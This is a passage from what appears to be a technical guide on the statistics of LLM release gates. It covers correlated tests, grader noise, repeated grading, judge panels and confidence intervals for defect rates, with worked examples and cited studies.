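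The main example has 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones. Each test passes an unacceptable candidate 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. The goal is 99% reliability, meaning that 99% of the candidates expected to clear the gate are acceptable.

The tests are independent, and there are 100 bad candidates for every good one at the start. A bad candidate passes a test with probability 0.30 and a good one with probability 0.95, so each test multiplies the ratio of bad to good by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. After eight tests the ratio is just under 0.01, which meets the target. About 66% of the good candidates (0.95^8) pass all eight.

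Pollanen models dependence between tests by giving every candidate a hidden score on each test. The candidate passes a test if its score exceeds a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the tests, and the rest is specific to one test. The correlation is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part. For a bad candidate, the common part represents how hard its flaw is for the whole suite to detect. A bad candidate that passes the first few tests will probably pass the next few as well, so each additional test removes fewer bad candidates.

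| Correlation of the hidden scores | Tests needed for 99% reliability | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the gate passes only 9.7% of the good candidates. Adding tests can raise reliability to any level the team wants, but if every test has to pass, the share of good candidates that pass the gate keeps falling toward zero.

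With a fixed suite of 20 tests, the share of good candidates that pass every test rises from 36% when the tests are independent to 56% at a correlation of 0.3, because the wrongful failures fall on fewer candidates. But the gate also lets through more bad candidates, and reliability drops from nearly 100% to 86%.

Requiring every test to pass is unnecessarily strict when the tests are independent. In the same example, a rule that requires only 15 of the 20 tests reaches 99.6% reliability and keeps nearly all the good candidates. When the tests have a correlation of 0.3, no rule based on these 20 tests reaches 99%. Pollanen adds that such a rule suits tests that all measure one underlying requirement. Candidates must still pass any check that is mandatory in its own right, such as a ban on a particular kind of dangerous answer.

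The results depend heavily on the assumed ratio of bad candidates to good ones. A hundred bad candidates for every good one may be realistic for a search through many intermediate versions from training, but a developer with one nearly finished model probably has better odds. If good and bad candidates were equally common, four independent tests would be enough for 99% reliability, and 81% of the good ones would pass the gate.

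They also depend on a correlation that teams seldom know. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 candidates, ten of them good, and requires all 12 tests to pass. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, 94% of the released candidates are expected to be good. If the correlation is 0.4, only 62% are expected to be good, and the expected number of bad releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Proving 99% reliability from data without assuming a correlation could take about 221,000 labeled bad candidates for the main pool and a shortlist of 20 possible gates, even if none of those candidates cleared the gate.

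Random noise in each verdict makes tests err more often, but it doesn't make them err together, as a shared grader bias does. Because of that bias, a team that adds more tests marked by the same grader may gain much less protection than it would if the tests erred independently.

### What real gates and repeated suites show

Few developers publish the outcomes of their release gates, but *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports 38 runs of a marketing assistant's gate over more than 20 internal releases. The gate promoted 36 of the builds, rejected the first two and held none for review. The two rejected builds fell well below the gate's minimum, with only 50% of the relevant answers showing supporting evidence when 80% was required.

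The gate was stable largely because of where its limits were set. The task success rate never fell below 91.5%, far above its 80% limit. On four consecutive runs of a 106-test suite, it was 93.4%, 97.2%, 91.5% and 96.2%, so with a 95% limit the first and third runs would have failed and the other two would have passed. These runs cannot show how often a model grader would reverse a decision on an unchanged model, because the developers were changing the system during this period and the gate calculated its scores from the system's logs.

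The safety pass rate was much closer to its limit, at 96% to 100% against a requirement of 95%, but it never crossed the limit because it hardly varied. It was exactly 97% in every run of the 59-test and 86-test suites.

Other gates react to very small changes. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) compares each new version of an application with the latest baseline on 60 samples per dataset, so one item is worth about 0.017. In one test, a deliberately altered version failed although two of its quality measures had fallen by only 0.01 and 0.02. If the grader in a gate like this passed one item half the time and graded the rest consistently, an unchanged version would score one item below its baseline a quarter of the time. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* describes the same difficulty for developers, since a two percent change in a score may mean that the model has improved or that the judge has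 drifted.

Several benchmark teams have repeated whole suites to check the precision of their scores, without applying a release limit. In *ComponentBench* (2026), AI agents that operate a computer attempted 278 tasks twice. GPT-5 mini, working from screen images, passed 52.5% of the tasks in both runs, so any limit on the pass rate would have led to the same release decision each time. Yet 17.3% of the task outcomes changed, with about 24 tasks going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The exact match in pass rates was partly luck, because 48 random changes would split evenly only about 11% of the time.

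*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) shows that a release gate's result could change between runs even if the grader were perfectly consistent. Ten model set-ups each attempted 31 physics software tasks five times, and a deterministic program marked the results. The standard deviation in each set-up's number of passes averaged 0.94 tasks, and its best and worst runs never differed by more than three. If a gate were set at a model's average number of passes, variation of this size would make two runs give different results about 42% of the time.

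Scores in *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorization for AI agents, varied by a similar amount. Five models each ran the full benchmark five times, and a single run differed from the model's five-run mean by an average of 3.0 percentage points. Each score used 45 pairs of scenarios, so that difference equals a little more than one pair.

*AgentLens* (2026) comes closer to separating the grader's variance from the model's. The benchmark combines formal checks of a coding agent's work with scores from a judge. Five runs of one GLM-5.1 set-up averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. With a hypothetical pass mark of 67, two runs would disagree on pass or fail about 47% of the time. With a pass mark of 65, they would disagree only about 1% or 2% of the time. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance, so most of these disagreements would come from tasks that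 the agent completed in some runs and not in others.

Ayyagari's re-grading of fixed answers is still the best evidence on noise from the grader alone, although it concerns rankings rather than passes and fails. A rule that released only the top three or top five models would have been stable with Gemini as the grader. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, one of those sets changed in roughly half of the run pairs.

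Item-level studies such as Tamba's cannot establish how often grader noise changes a release decision. A 50% flip rate on one borderline answer can decide the outcome for a model one verdict from the limit, but it has no effect on a model far inside it. To find its own gate flip rate, a team has to know how its grader's verdicts vary and how close the model's score is to the limit.

It can learn both by grading one set of stored answers several times. Counting how many gradings pass gives only a rough estimate of P. If three of ten gradings pass, for example, P could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The team can use more of the information in the individual verdicts by simulating new gradings. For each simulated grading, it picks one of the ten verdicts for each item at random, counts the defective ones, and compares the count with the limit. After thousands of repetitions, the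 share of simulated gradings that pass estimates P, and 2P(1−P) gives the chance that a second grading would have reversed the decision.

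## How many times should each answer be graded?

One grade per answer is enough when a model's score is far from the limit. Near the limit, a team should grade the same answers several times and average the verdicts. If the same money could buy new prompts, repeated grading is worthwhile only when a grade costs much less than a new prompt.

### Averaging and majority voting

In the 300-item example, the gate allows six defects. The grader always marks four answers defective and marks another six defective half the time. If the team averages five runs, those six answers get 30 verdicts in total. The average defect count is four plus a fifth of the defective verdicts among those 30, so the model passes only if ten or fewer of them are defective, which has a probability of 4.9%.

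A majority vote does not help when a grader is equally likely to mark an answer defective or not. The chance of a "defective" majority is 50% whether the grader runs once or five times.

| Method | Chance of passing | Chance that two evaluations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 34% | 45% |
| Average of three runs | 12% | 21% |
| Average of five runs | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.7% | 1.3% |
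| Majority vote of five runs | 34% | 45% |

Averaging brings the result closer to the grader's long-run count, which is seven here, a fail. If there were only two answers that the grader always marked defective, the long-run count would be five, and averaging five runs would raise the chance of passing from 89% to 98%. With a long-run count of exactly six, two evaluations would disagree about half the time even after averaging.

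A majority vote helps when most borderline answers lean one way. If the grader marks an answer defective 10% of the time, a majority of five runs does so 0.9% of the time. The medicine suite has 12 borderline answers that lean one way and eight that split evenly. Taking a majority of five runs raises the suite's chance of passing from 88% to 96% and lowers the chance of disagreement from 22% to about 8%. Averaging five runs does slightly better, at 98% and about 4%. On a single answer, the vote is steadier than the average only if the grader gives its usual verdict at least 85% of the time.

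Averaging and voting also measure different things. Suppose a suite contains 60 acceptable answers that the grader marks defective 10% of the time. These answers add six defects to the average count, however many times the grader runs, but only about 0.5 to the count from a five-way vote. The vote removes most of these false alarms because the grader is usually right about these answers. But if the same 60 answers were truly defective, the vote would miss nearly all of them. A team that switches from averaging to voting therefore needs to reconsider its limit on the defect count.

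Neither method helps if the grader runs at temperature zero and simply repeats its verdict.

### Reading the token probabilities once

A grader that gives its verdict as its first word calculates a probability for "defective" before the software picks the word. If the service reports that probability, the team can add up the probabilities instead of counting verdicts. In the 300-item example, the sum is 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, so one pass over the answers gives the number that the average count would approach over many runs. Rounding differences also matter less, because a change from 0.501 to 0.499 reverses a greedy verdict but hardly affects the sum.

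Miller recommends this method for scoring a target model's answers to multiple-choice questions. In his true/false example, the method removes two-thirds of the variance, compared with one-third for sampling each answer twice and five-ninths for sampling it six times. The same algebra applies to a grader's verdicts.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the probabilities also make graders more accurate. It compared a grader's most likely judgment with the average of all possible judgments, weighted by probability. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. On safety questions, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7% when the grader scored each answer separately without writing an explanation. Some of the overall gain came from breaking ties between equal scores, so a grader that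 only chooses between "acceptable" and "defective" may gain less.

The method works poorly if the grader reasons first, because the probability then reflects only one line of reasoning. Asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation reduced the average spread of its separate scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team whose grader reasons first has to generate the whole reply again and average the verdicts.

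### New prompts or repeated grades?

A team with a fixed budget can buy more prompts or more grades per answer. Let σ_b² be the variance between items in the probability of a defective verdict, and σ_w² the average variance of the grader's verdict on a single item. With n prompts, one answer to each and R grades per answer, the variance of the observed defect rate is:

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR)

More prompts reduce both terms, while more grades reduce only the second. Suppose a prompt with its answer costs c_p and a grade costs c_g. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_p + R·c_g) prompts, and the variance becomes:

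(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) × (c_p + R·c_g) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on R. One is σ_b²·c_g·R, which grows with every extra grade, and the other is σ_w²·c_p/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

Best R = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_p/c_g)]

In the earlier 500-item suite with a 4% defect rate, σ_w² is 0.01 and σ_b² is 0.0284. If specialists write the prompts, so that each prompt with its answer costs $2, and each grade costs 2 cents, the best R is √((0.01/0.0284) × (2/0.02)), or about six grades per answer.

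Suppose software generates the prompts for an AI agent. Each prompt costs 50 cents, including the agent's attempt, and grading the full record of what the agent did costs $1. Coding records in the benchmark from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) average about 49,000 tokens. If the variances are the same as before, the best R is √(0.352 × 0.5), or about 0.4, so the team should grade each record once. The table shows what $1,000 buys in each case.

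| Case | Grades per answer | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader | 1 | 495 | 0.88 points |
| Cheap grader | 3 | 485 | 0.81 points |
| Cheap grader | 6 | 471 | 0.80 points |
| Cheap grader | 20 | 416 | 0.83 points |
| Costly grader | 1 | 666 | 0.76 points |
| Costly grader | 5 | 181 | 1.30 points |

With the cheap grader, three grades per answer are almost as good as six, but grading five times with the costly one makes the estimate much worse because it uses up the money for prompts. For this suite, a second grade is worthwhile only if a prompt costs at least 5.7 times as much as a grade. If grades were the only cost, repeat grades would never be worthwhile, because the grader's part of the variance depends only on the total number of grades. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about noise in a benchmark with a fixed number of grader calls.

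Messing found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, adding new questions was also a better use of the budget than repeating questions. Asking the target model each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for more questions and then for different wordings.

If new answers cost little to generate, the team should grade a new answer each time instead of regrading the same one. On the 500-item suite, grading one answer per prompt five times lowers the standard error from 0.88 to 0.78 points. Grading five answers per prompt once each lowers it to 0.67, because this also averages out the target model's randomness.

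If the question is only whether grading the same 500 answers again would reverse the decision, new prompts are irrelevant, and grading each answer five times cuts the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.20 points.

### Re-grading only some of the answers

Most repeated grades are wasted on answers whose verdict never changes. Five full runs of the 300-item suite take 1,500 grades. If the team knew which six answers had evenly split verdicts, it could get the same precision with 324 grades by grading those answers five times and the rest once.

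*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for finding such items during grading. The method grades every item a few times, estimates how much each item's score varies, and then gives each additional grade to the item whose average is least certain at that point. On a public set of rated answers, it matched the accuracy of the best practical alternatives with almost half as many grades. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several graders with different prices and error levels.

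Saha and colleagues minimize the largest error on any single item, so they make the number of grades per item proportional to the variance of its score. A defect rate is an average, and the best number of grades per item for estimating an average is proportional to the standard deviation. An answer with a 50% chance of a defective verdict should therefore get five grades for every three given to an answer with a 10% chance. Their method would give it 25 for every nine.

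Choosing which answers to re-grade based on their first verdict can bias the measured defect rate. For example, a team might re-grade only the failures and count an answer as defective only if it fails again. An answer that the grader passes half the time would then pass 75% of the time, because it passes half the time on the first grade and half of the remaining cases on the second. Taking the majority of three grades doesn't fix this if only failures get the extra two grades, because the same answer would still pass 62.5% of the time.

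Re-grading every answer whose first two verdicts disagree treats passes and failures alike, but it can still bias an average. An answer with a 10% chance of being graded "defective" gets two "acceptable" verdicts 81% of the time, and the team then records it as fully acceptable. In most of the remaining cases, the extra grades pull its average back toward 10%. On average, the answer therefore adds much less than 0.1 to the count of defective answers. The team can avoid this bias by using the first verdicts only to decide how many grades each answer needs, then calculating the rate from fresh grades.

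A team that uses a majority vote of three can grade every answer twice and add a third grade only where the first two disagree. The result is the same as a full three-way vote, because a third grade can't overturn two that agree. In the medicine suite, this takes about 807 grades instead of 1,200.

### Panels of different graders

Grading repeatedly with one model cannot correct its bias, so some teams combine several models. For the 141 AILuminate answers, Messing estimated that using three graders with three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single grading. This required nine gradings per answer. Adding two more wordings and repeating every grading eight times cut the standard error by only another 5%, but required 120 gradings per answer. The standard error here includes uncertainty about which grader the team might have chosen.

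A panel doesn't have to cost more than a single grader. *CyclicJudge* shuffles the items and rotates them among the graders, so that each grader marks an equal share and differences in average strictness cancel out. In a test with five grades per question, a single grader chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time. Rotation reduced this to 20%. The comparison takes the full panel's average as correct, so it doesn't test for errors that all the graders share.

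Shared errors limit what any panel can achieve. If k graders have errors of equal variance and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ (rho), the panel's average is only as precise as that of this many independent graders:

Effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.39, nine graders are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of graders can be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the study compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Five graders provided 90% of the full panel's effective size.

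*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger correlations among leading models, including on safety. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labeling products in online shops.

| Panel | Task | Graders | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence meaning | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
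| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | General answer quality | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | General answer quality | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Which answer is safer? | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 300 pairs of answers from the safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the models individually averaged 71%. A mixed panel of six leading and five small open models was right 71.3% of the time, which is only ten more pairs than the three-model vote. On general questions, the three leading models beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%.

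Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the people who wrote the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident mistakes by a cheaper type of grader. On the same cases, three language models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent. One explanation the paper considers is that the written criterion clearly supports one answer and the human label gives another. A release team that finds such cases should check the wording of its rule before adding graders.

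Studies disagree on whether a panel beats its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* did, but Kohli's was 0.2 percentage points ahead of its best member on one dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points behind on two others. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority of five graders identified the system that people preferred in 20 of 23 comparisons. Two of the five each identified it in 22 on their own, but GPT-6 Luna did so in only seven, and it still disagreed with people in the other 16 at the largest number of verdicts tested. A panel therefore protects a team that doesn't know which grader is best from choosing a poor one, though a single grader may do as well if the team has enough human labels to identify the best.

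Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of graders on safety comparisons. The panels agreed with human raters 70% or 71% of the time, about the same as the best single grader. However, a panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was much less sensitive than individual graders to irrelevant features such as an added apology, although apologies and answer order still affected it. The researchers chose this combination partly because Claude and Llama favored opposite positions when comparing two answers. They based the choice on results from the same tests, so the improvement might be smaller on new data.

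### Why published advice differs

Published recommendations range from one grade to 50, mainly because they serve different purposes. Yagubyan wants a reliable verdict on each comparison, which took a majority vote of 11 runs. The study therefore recommends a minimum of ten runs, with 20 for publication and 50 for decisions such as a model release. To save money, it suggests screening with five to ten runs and using 20 to 50 only for the ambiguous cases.

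Studies that measure agreement with people recommend fewer runs. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) favors three votes, which raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863. Five and seven votes gave lower overall correlations than three, but differences this small could be due to chance. Peng and colleagues also found that voting improves accuracy with diminishing returns, as expected when some errors recur on every run.

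Messing's results favor more graders over more repeats because they concern the average over a whole suite.

For a release gate, the right number depends on the distance from the limit. Let s be the standard deviation of the defect count between single runs, and d the distance between the long-run count and the limit. To have about a 95% chance of landing on the same side of the limit as the long-run count, a team needs to average roughly this many runs:

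R = (1.645 × s/d)²

s² is half the mean flip rate times the number of items. In the 300-item example, s is 1.22 and d is 1, so the formula gives 4.1, which rounds up to five runs. The team would need 17 runs if the long-run count were half a defect from the limit, but only one if it were three defects away. The team doesn't know d in advance but can estimate it from a few initial runs.

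## How do you put a confidence interval on a defect rate?

If a grader marks 6 of 300 answers defective, the observed rate is 2%, and a good 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. A team can calculate this interval from the two counts alone if the prompts are unrelated and each has one answer and one verdict. If answers are graded repeatedly or prompts are related, the team needs a method that treats each prompt, or each group of related prompts, as a single unit.

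### What the interval claims

If a team ran its evaluation 1,000 times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 950 of the intervals would contain the rate being estimated. The 95% is not the probability that the rate lies between 0.9% and 4.3%, which would also depend on what the team believed before the test.

The team has to say what would change if it repeated the evaluation. If it would use new prompts, the interval estimates the rate the grader would report over all the prompts the team might have written. If it would collect new answers to the same 300 prompts, the interval estimates the average rate on those prompts. If it would only re-grade the stored answers, the interval estimates the long-run rate on those answers. The interval is narrower in each case than in the one before, as the standard error was for the 500-item suite.

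NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST also fits a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question. The regression's intervals for accuracy on similar questions in general are narrower than those from simple averages, but they depend on more assumptions.

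All of these targets are rates of "defective" verdicts, so if the grader is biased, the true defect rate can fall outside even a perfectly calculated interval.

### Three intervals for 6 defects in 300

Let n be the number of prompts, x the number of defective verdicts and p̂ the observed rate x/n. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The simplest interval assumes that p̂ is roughly normally distributed around the target:

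Normal approximation: p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1−p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval also uses a normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from p̂. It contains every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives:

Wilson: [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more defects would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would:

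Lower limit L: sum from k = x to n of [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] × L^k × (1−L)^(n−k) = 0.025

Upper limit U: sum from k = 0 to x of [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] × U^k × (1−U)^(n−k) = 0.025

Statistical software solves both equations directly. The table works through all three methods for x = 6 and n = 300.

| Method | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2% ± 1.96 × 0.81% | 0.42% to 3.58% |
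| Wilson | 2.61% ± 1.69% | 0.92% to 4.29% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6 or more defects have a 2.5% chance at 0.74%; 6 or fewer have a 2.5% chance at 4.30% | 0.74% to 4.30% |

The normal interval extends equally far above and below 2%. The other two extend further above it than below, because a count cannot fall below zero and low counts are common even when the true rate is higher. The upper limit usually matters most for safety, and here the normal interval understates it by 0.7 percentage points.

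The normal approximation gets worse as the number of defects falls. With one to three defects in 300, the interval's lower limit is negative. With zero defects, p̂(1−p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the team knows the rate exactly.

The normal interval also misses the grader's long-run rate over new prompts far too often. Suppose that rate is 1%. The normal interval contains 1% only if the count is from two to eight, which happens about 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from counts of zero or one, where the whole interval lies below 1% and makes the model look safer than it is. The Wilson interval contains 1% for any count up to six, which happens 97% of the time.

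### When the grader finds no defects

Suppose the grader marks none of the 300 answers defective. If the underlying rate is θ, the probability of this result is (1−θ)^300. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1−θ)^300 = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

For small rates, the natural logarithm of 1−θ is close to −θ, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 prompts with no defective verdicts. With 300 prompts, one defective verdict raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%.

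The one-sided bound puts all 5% of the permitted error on one side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is higher, at 1.22%, because it allows only 2.5% on that side. A report should state which of the two it gives.

The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. If the 300 prompts are 60 requests, each worded in five ways, and the model treats all five wordings alike, finding no defects in 300 prompts is only as informative as finding none in 60, so the upper bound is 4.9%.

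### From Miller's error bars to small-sample methods

In a November 2024 paper, Miller collected the standard statistical tools for language model evaluations. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, giving the number of questions, and using larger standard errors when questions come in groups. The basic interval uses the normal approximation, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. Later researchers kept Miller's treatment of groups and pairs but tested how well the intervals work on small evaluations.

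The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true scores. They drew 100 scores evenly from between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each score at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson intervals came close to it at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

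The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over scores from 0 to 1. It is usually larger for safety evaluations, because their defect rates tend to be near one end of that range, where the normal approximation is worst. At a true rate of 1%, the normal interval's coverage can fall to 80% even with 300 prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). For 6 defects in 300 this is Beta(7, 295), and its middle 95% runs from 0.94% to 4.29%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. If the team accepts the prior, it can say that the rate has a 95% probability of being in that range. A prior based on earlier versions of the model could give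 a narrower interval, but if the new version behaves differently, that prior pulls the result toward the old rate.

The Bayesian approach extends to grouped questions by giving each group its own rate and estimating how much the groups differ. In simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method whose intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended at every sample size. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes, which favors it, but it still did well when the researchers changed the distribution of true scores.

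Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations for evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using synthetic data and samples from real benchmarks. The results support the Wilson interval for a single rate, and Arawjo strongly warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For comparing two models on the same questions, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster.

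### Why 300 prompts graded five times are not 1,500 samples

Suppose a team grades each of its 300 answers five times. The grader marks four answers defective all five times, three answers three times, and another three answers twice. That makes 35 defective verdicts out of 1,500, or 2.33%. The binomial formula with n = 1,500 gives a standard error of 0.39 percentage points, and the Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 3.2%.

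That interval is too narrow because the formula assumes 1,500 independent results. Once the grader has marked a clearly defective answer defective, four more verdicts on it add almost no information. Treating each prompt's average as one result gives a standard error of 0.77 points, twice what the formula gave.

The pooled figure is also wrong if the team only wants to know the long-run rate on the stored answers. The only uncertainty then comes from the six answers with mixed verdicts, which give a standard error of about 0.20 points, half the pooled figure.

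Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of the same size in real data. They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each and checked the solutions with a program. For a typical model, the interval that pooled all 495 results was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In simulations, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. The repeats were new answers from the target model, but repeated grades cause the same problem.

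### The clustered standard error

A cluster is a group of results that may resemble one another, such as five verdicts on one answer or verdicts on five wordings of one request. The clustered standard error allows for this resemblance by adding up the results within each cluster before it squares them:

Clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of (s − s̄) within the cluster)²]

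Here s is a single verdict, s̄ is the overall rate and n is the total number of verdicts. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of 60 requests in five wordings each, with one grade per prompt and six defective verdicts. Four of them belong to request A and two to request B. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the overall rate, 0.02, from every verdict.
2. Add up the differences within each request.
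3. Square the 60 sums and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by 300.

| Request | Defective verdicts | Sum of differences | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 3.9 | 15.21 |
| B | 2 of 5 | 1.9 | 3.61 |
| Each of the other 58 | 0 of 5 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 6 of 300 | 0 | 19.40 |

The square root of 19.40 is 4.40, and dividing by 300 gives a clustered standard error of 1.47 points, compared with 0.81 from the simple formula. If the six defects had come from six different requests, the clustered standard error would have been 0.77 points, close to the simple one. The effect of clustering also varies across real benchmarks. When Miller applied the method to RACE-H, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. On MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, it rose by 88%, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

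The design effect is the squared ratio of the two standard errors, here about 3.3, so the 300 prompts carry roughly as much information as 91 unrelated ones (300/3.3). If clusters have equal size m and the correlation between results in the same cluster is ρ, the design effect is about 1 + (m−1)ρ.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 clustered standard errors gives an interval from −0.9% to 4.9%. The lower limit is impossible because a defect rate can't be negative, a problem this method often has when the rate is near zero. One remedy is to use the effective sample size of 91 in the Wilson formula, which gives 0.5% to 7.4%. This interval is still rough, because only two requests produced any defects and the design effect depends heavily on them.

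The problem becomes severe when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested 100 mathematics problems that came either from 100 templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates instead of 100, the score's standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the target 51% of the time instead of 99%. Resampling whole templates raised that coverage to 85%, still well short of 95%.

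A few clusters are not enough to estimate reliably how much clusters differ. Qiu therefore estimated ρ, the correlation between results from the same cluster, from earlier results on other questions and used it to widen the simple interval. With ρ = 0.74 and 10 variants per template, the interval had to be 2.8 times as wide. Widening it raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the designs with fewer templates. For software tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.04, so a safety team should estimate it from its own prompts.

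### The two-level bootstrap

With repeated grades, the bootstrap needs two levels of resampling, one for prompts and one for the verdicts on each prompt. Zhou and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw as many prompts as the suite contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. For each drawn prompt, draw as many verdicts as it has, again with repeats allowed.
3. Calculate the defect rate of the resulting artificial data set.
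4. Repeat these steps 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates as the interval.

A suite of four prompts, each graded three times, illustrates one round. A verdict of 1 means defective. The original verdicts are 1, 1, 1 for prompt A; 1, 0, 1 for B; and 0, 0, 0 for both C and D, so the defect rate is 5/12, or 42%.

| Draw | Prompt drawn | Verdicts drawn from that prompt |
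|---|---|---|
| First | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| Second | D | 0, 0, 0 |
| Third | B | 0, 1, 0 |
| Fourth | A | 1, 1, 1 |

This round has 6 defective verdicts out of 12, or 50%. Another round might draw prompts C, D, B and C, get 1, 1, 1 from B and only 0s from the others, and give a rate of 25%. Four prompts are far too few for a real interval, but the steps are the same for 300 prompts.

The second level counts some of the grader's noise twice, because each prompt's average already contains it. In the suite with 35 defective verdicts out of 1,500, it raises the standard error from 0.77 to 0.79 points. Zhou and colleagues found that it widened their intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%. This roughly made up for the bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too narrow, and coverage was between 94.9% and 95.6%.

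Those simulations used average pass rates of about 35%, 64% and 81%, so they don't show that the method works for a 1% defect rate. If a suite has no defective verdicts, every artificial data set also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The team should then use the zero-defect bound, with n no larger than the number of unrelated prompts. When the team builds artificial data sets from groups of related prompts, it should draw whole groups in the first step.

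### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose a team tests an old and a new version of its model on the same 300 unrelated prompts. The grader marks 18 of the old version's answers defective (6%) and 9 of the new version's (3%). The separate Wilson intervals are 3.8% to 9.3% and 1.6% to 5.6%. Their overlap does not settle whether the new version is better, because the intervals don't reflect which prompts each version failed on.

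| | New version defective | New version acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Old version defective | 8 | 10 |
| Old version acceptable | 1 | 281 |

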